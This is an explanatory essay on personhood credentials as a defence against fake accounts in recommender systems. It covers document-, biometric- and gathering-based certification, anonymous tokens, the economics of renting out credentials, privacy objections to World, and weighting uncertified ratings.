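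*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that shows its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from the same certifier, and that reveals nothing else. Its contributors, who include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, disagree about which form of certification is best.

### Replacing lost credentials without creating extra ones

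A certifier has to check whether each newcomer already has a credential, replace lost credentials, and cancel stolen ones. Replacing and cancelling credentials conflicts with privacy, because a certifier that keeps no record of who received which credential can't tell which one to cancel when someone reports a loss. If it issues a replacement anyway, that person may have two credentials.

Short expiry dates limit how many credentials someone can collect by falsely reporting losses. If credentials last a year, someone who falsely reports a loss every month has 12 working credentials by the end of the year. If credentials expire after a month, they never have more than one or two. Adler and colleagues suggest that some certifiers could do without a reliable recovery process, since anyone who lost a credential would only have to wait for the next renewal.

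Renewal creates a further problem for recommenders, because ratings stay in the data after the credential behind them expires. If a service recognises people by their credentials, someone with a new credential looks like a new person and can open a second account. The certifier can prevent this by linking the new credential to the same identity as the old one. Otherwise the service has to discard the ratings of accounts that don't renew.

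### Documents, irises and gatherings

A private certifier can use government-issued documents. The chip in a modern passport holds digitally signed data that a phone can read, so the certifier can check that the passport is genuine. It then marks the passport number as used and refuses the same passport next time, without recording which credential it issued for it. Photos of documents are much weaker evidence. According to Adler and colleagues, AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and criminals can buy photos of real people holding up their passports.

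When credentials are based on identity documents, a person can get as many credentials as they have documents. Someone with two nationalities may have two passports, while about 850 million people have no official identity document.

Biometric enrolment needs no documents. The certifier measures part of the body, such as the iris, and compares the result with the measurements of everyone already enrolled. The number of comparisons grows with the membership, so even rare errors matter. If two different people's measurements match by mistake once in a billion comparisons, a system with 10 million people enrolled would wrongly turn away about 1% of newcomers. At one mistake in ten million, it would turn away 63%. Requiring a closer match would reduce these errors but let more people enrol twice.

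The best-known biometric scheme is World, co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It had 6 million members in July 2024, far more than similar schemes. A device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises. According to Claw Times, which cites CoinDesk, World deletes the images after processing and sends only fragments of code across a network to check that the person hasn't registered before. Torpey (2026) explains in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that a signed copy of the image stays on the person's phone so that the app can later compare it with a selfie.

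World released a new version of World ID in April 2026. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that a person can now use one identity on several devices, change its keys and recover it after losing a phone. The older version tied the credential to the device used at enrolment. By October the app was available in more than 150 countries, but users still had to visit an Orb to prove that they were unique humans, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

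In-person gatherings, sometimes called pseudonym parties, can certify people without documents or biometric records. Everyone who wants a credential goes to one of several meeting places at an agreed time. The organisers close the doors and give each person one credential on the way out. Nobody can attend two meetings at once, so nobody gets two credentials. This meets Douceur's condition that all identities be tested at the same time, and the resource tested is a human body, of which everyone has exactly one. But a corrupt organiser could issue credentials to invented people, and everyone has to attend again whenever the credentials expire. Adler and colleagues mention such gatherings only briefly, as a way to choose the first trusted members of a network in which people vouch for one another.

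Government documents are also becoming digital. The European Union told every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by December 24, 2026, but only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). A Latvian official now expects the wallet in the first half of 2027, as Daily Baltic reports in *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The wallet will be optional and will hold digital versions of identity cards, driving licences and education records. People will be able to use it to prove who they are, although a recommender doesn't need that much information.

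### Recognising people without knowing who they are

To allow one account per person, a film site only has to notice when the same person signs up twice. Adler and colleagues sketch a way to do this without revealing the person's name:

1. When Alice enrols, her phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The certifier adds the public key to a list.
2. When she joins the film site, her phone proves that her secret key matches one of the keys on the list, without revealing which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
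3. Her phone also calculates a token from her secret key and the site's name. The result is always the same for the same key and site, and the site can't work backwards from it to the key.
4. The site stores the token and refuses to open another account with the same one.

Alice would get a different token for a bookshop, so the film site and the bookshop couldn't use their tokens to link her accounts, even if the certifier helped them.

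Checco, Bianchi and Leith (2015), in *BLC*, propose anonymous tokens for a recommender, using blind signatures. The recommender signs a serial number without seeing it, and the user later submits the signed number with a rating. The example below uses RSA signatures with tiny numbers, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The recommender signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it, which gives back the original number.

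1. Alice picks the serial number 5 and a secret blinding number, 2. She multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
2. She logs in and sends the 7. The recommender checks that she hasn't used up her allowance of tokens, then signs it. 7⁷ is 823,543, which leaves a remainder of 28.
3. Alice divides 28 by her blinding number and gets 14. This is a valid signature for 5, because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5.
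4. Later, without logging in, she submits a rating with the numbers 5 and 14. The recommender checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used 5 before.

The recommender received a 7 from Alice and a 5 from an anonymous user. It can't connect them, because other blinding numbers would have turned other serial numbers into 7. If the numbers were hundreds of digits long, nobody else could work out how to sign.

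Checco and colleagues suggest limiting each user's tokens by requiring a login or a payment, or by capping the number issued in a given period. None of these measures prevents one person from having several logins, so the scheme would still need a certifier at the second step.

They wanted anonymous ratings because a person's list of ratings is often unique. Someone who knows a few of Alice's opinions from another site may be able to pick out her account, even if it has no name. Using a separate token for each site doesn't prevent this, so in their recommender, people with similar tastes submit ratings under a shared name.

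Checco and colleagues acknowledge that shared names make fake ratings harder to control. Someone with 50 tokens could use them all on one film, because the recommender normally receives several ratings of the same film under one name. A token calculated from both the film's title and the site's name would prevent that. But DSybil and the influence limiter still couldn't work, because they rely on identifying which ratings came from the same account. One token per site suits them better, since the site can follow an account's record without learning who owns it.

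### When 1% rent out their credentials

A credential proves that a real person enrolled, but that person may let someone else use it. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if services let people use credentials without limits. People in these farms would pass the check and then hand the account to a bot, much as hired workers already solve registration puzzles.

Suppose a service has 10 million certified users and 1% of them rent out their credentials. An attacker could then control up to 100,000 accounts that pass every check. The table shows what share of an average item's ratings those accounts could supply if honest users rated items as often as users in the public datasets do.

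| Rating habits as on | Honest raters of an average item | Attacker's share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 118,000 | 46% |
| Digg | 25,000 | 80% |
| MovieLens | 18,000 | 85% |
| Amazon | 2 | almost 100% |

In a ballot where everybody voted, the same attacker would have only 1% of the votes. To match the number of honest raters of an item, the attacker has to rent a share of credentials equal to the share of users who normally rate an item. That share is 1.2% in the Netflix data and 0.18%, or about one person in 550, in MovieLens.

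The 1% is an assumption, but 100,000 people would plausibly accept such an offer, since the Facebook groups for refunded Amazon reviewers had about 368,000 memberships between them. Some of those reviewers received about $6 on top of their refund. At that price per credential, renting enough to match the 18,000 honest raters of a film would cost about $109,000, compared with $1,800 for uncertified accounts at 10 cents each. Outnumbering the two honest raters of an Amazon product would take three credentials, which would cost $18.

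Adler and colleagues argue that a one-per-person limit makes credentials harder to buy, because the supply is small and sellers give up the only one they have. They also point out that a service can ban cheats permanently, since they can't get another credential. Both deterrents should work well on people who use the service, but someone who never looks at film recommendations loses little by renting out their account on a film site.

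Privacy makes this worse because a person's tokens for different sites don't match, so someone banned from one site can still rent out an account on another. The mismatch also prevents platforms from sharing information in the way Vu and colleagues studied.

Repeated checks make renting a credential more expensive, though honest users would have to complete them too. World offers a check for Zoom video calls, which Torpey describes as a three-way match between the Orb image, a live selfie and the video. Its badge lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. If a person who rents out a credential charged $1 for each selfie, keeping an account for a year would cost $365 with daily checks and about $12 with monthly ones. An attacker who only wants to rate one film would need a single check. The extra cost matters more under DSybil or the influence limiter, where an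 account needs time to build influence.

A stolen credential is easier to deal with because its owner has a reason to report the theft. If the owner can cancel it quickly, the thief has little time to use it.

### What a limit makes possible

Several of the guarantees for recommenders depend on a limit on the number or share of fake accounts. Without certification, an operator has to guess that limit or impose it with puzzles. With certification, the number of credentials sets a limit. In the earlier DSybil example, Alice could get at most 867 bad items even if 10 million certified people all sold their votes. If only 100,000 did, she could get at most 633.

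The table compares those 100,000 rented credentials with 10 billion uncertified fakes. The last row shows how many films Alice has to rate before Yan and Van Roy's method can keep the average loss of accuracy to five percentage points, assuming there are 10 million accounts besides the uncertified fakes.

| | 10 billion fakes | 100,000 rented credentials |
|---|---|---|
| DSybil: most bad items Alice can get | 1,200 | 633 |
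| Influence limiter: film at which an accurate rater gets full influence | 33rd | 17th |
| Linear filtering: ratings Alice must supply | 1,382 | 2 |

The first two methods already work well against huge numbers of fake accounts, so certification improves them by only about a factor of two. It helps linear filtering far more, because that guarantee depends on the share of accounts that are fake, which falls from 99.9% to 1%. The average MovieLens user has rated many times more films than the new guarantee requires, but a single targeted film is still vulnerable.

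Certification helps less when misleading ratings come from real people using their own credentials, such as Amazon's refunded buyers or coordinated users like those in De Toni and colleagues' work. It also doesn't improve anyone's judgement. An honest person who misjudges a product affects the average rating as much as a fake account that gives the same rating.

### Real-name rules and verified accounts

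From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post, in an effort to reduce abuse. Users could still appear under pseudonyms. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, finding no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts. A year earlier, hackers had stolen the personal details of about 35 million users from the company behind two popular South Korean sites, Nate and Cyworld.

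The rule was meant to change how real people behaved, so its poor results are weak evidence about whether certification would reduce fake ratings. The theft is better evidence of what can go wrong when companies store identity records.

Platforms have also introduced their own checks. Elon Musk, X's owner, said the company offers paid subscriptions partly to fight bots. Adler and colleagues object that fees burden poorer users most and don't stop the most profitable attacks, and that people can use virtual payment cards to pass a check for a valid credit card. Tinder began testing World's credential in Japan and is extending it to other countries, including the United States, according to Claw Times. In October 2026, World began offering its Zoom check to businesses generally, with Bain Capital among the first partners.

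These schemes show that companies will try certification, but there seems to be little evidence yet of how much it reduces fake accounts. Measuring the reduction would require counting fakes before and after, and Adler and colleagues note that there is no standard way to count AI-run accounts across platforms. Certification is also easier for a dating app or a video call than for a recommender. One fake colleague on a call can do serious harm, but the company knows roughly who should be there.

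### Privacy, exclusion and power

Regulators have objected most strongly to how World collects data. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning, finding its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data in May 2025 because World had obtained people's consent by offering its cryptocurrency. The Philippines raised a similar objection that October and ordered World to stop. Torpey reports that authorities have also acted in other countries, including Spain, Portugal and Indonesia. Paying people to enrol may also attract those most likely to rent out their credentials afterwards.

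Adler and colleagues respond to the general privacy objection by arguing that a certifier needs to keep very little information. They add that if fake accounts overwhelm online services, governments and companies may demand full legal identification, which would reveal much more than an anonymous credential does. This is a good argument for choosing anonymous credentials over identity cards, but a weaker one for using them in recommenders that can limit harm without any certification. People may also censor themselves if they wrongly believe that someone can trace their ratings, and few users can check the cryptography.

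Certification also excludes people who lack documents, live far from an Orb or don't trust any certifier. Refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. Unlike a bank or a benefits office, a recommender can serve everyone and require certification only for ratings that affect other people. But it then couldn't use one excluded person's ratings to improve another's recommendations, so excluded people will get worse recommendations if they like different films from everyone else.

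A certifier also has power over whoever depends on it. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and a company could decide which services may use its system. A dishonest certifier could issue credentials to people who don't exist. Services would struggle to notice, because they can't see which credential a user holds. However, a public list with 12 million keys in a country of 10 million people would expose the fraud. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits, and several certifiers so that people have a choice.

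If a service lets people choose among several certifiers, each person can get one credential from each. With five certifiers, the 100,000 people who rent out credentials could supply up to 500,000 accounts. That would be a serious problem for an average or a majority vote, but it would raise DSybil's limit only from 633 bad items to 700. Services can reduce the overlap by choosing certifiers that serve different people, such as states that each accept only their own residents.

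### Letting uncertified accounts count for less

A service can certify some accounts and leave others uncertified. Adler and colleagues suggest labelling certified accounts, promoting what they post or letting users filter out the rest. For a recommender, the obvious equivalent is to give less weight to ratings from uncertified accounts.

Suppose 18,000 honest people rate a film, and 20% of them have a credential. If each uncertified rating has a hundredth of the weight of a certified one, the honest ratings have a total weight of 3,600 + 144, or 3,744. An attacker needs 374,400 uncertified accounts to match them, which cost $37,440 at 10 cents each. Without weighting, the attacker would need only 18,000 accounts, which cost $1,800.

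The attacker could instead rent 3,744 credentials. Each one has the same effect as 100 uncertified accounts, so renting is cheaper if a credential costs less than $10. At $6 each, the attack would cost about $22,500. Further reducing the weight of uncertified accounts would therefore not stop this attacker, and it would make rented credentials more valuable.

The lower weight also doesn't limit the number of uncertified fakes. To limit their effect, the service has to cap the total weight of uncertified accounts, as Tournesol roughly does. If the cap is a tenth of the certified accounts' total weight and certified users give a film an average of 3, uncertified fakes rating it 5 can raise the average to at most 3.18, however many there are. Honest people without credentials have to share the capped weight with the fakes, as they do on Tournesol.

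A cap also works only if enough certified people rate each item. Proof of Humanity, a smaller scheme than World, had about 17,000 members in 2022. If they all used one film site and rated as often as MovieLens users, the average film would have about 31 certified ratings. If they all used one shop and rated as often as Amazon customers, hardly any product would have even one, and the operator would have to trust uncertified reviews or show no rating.
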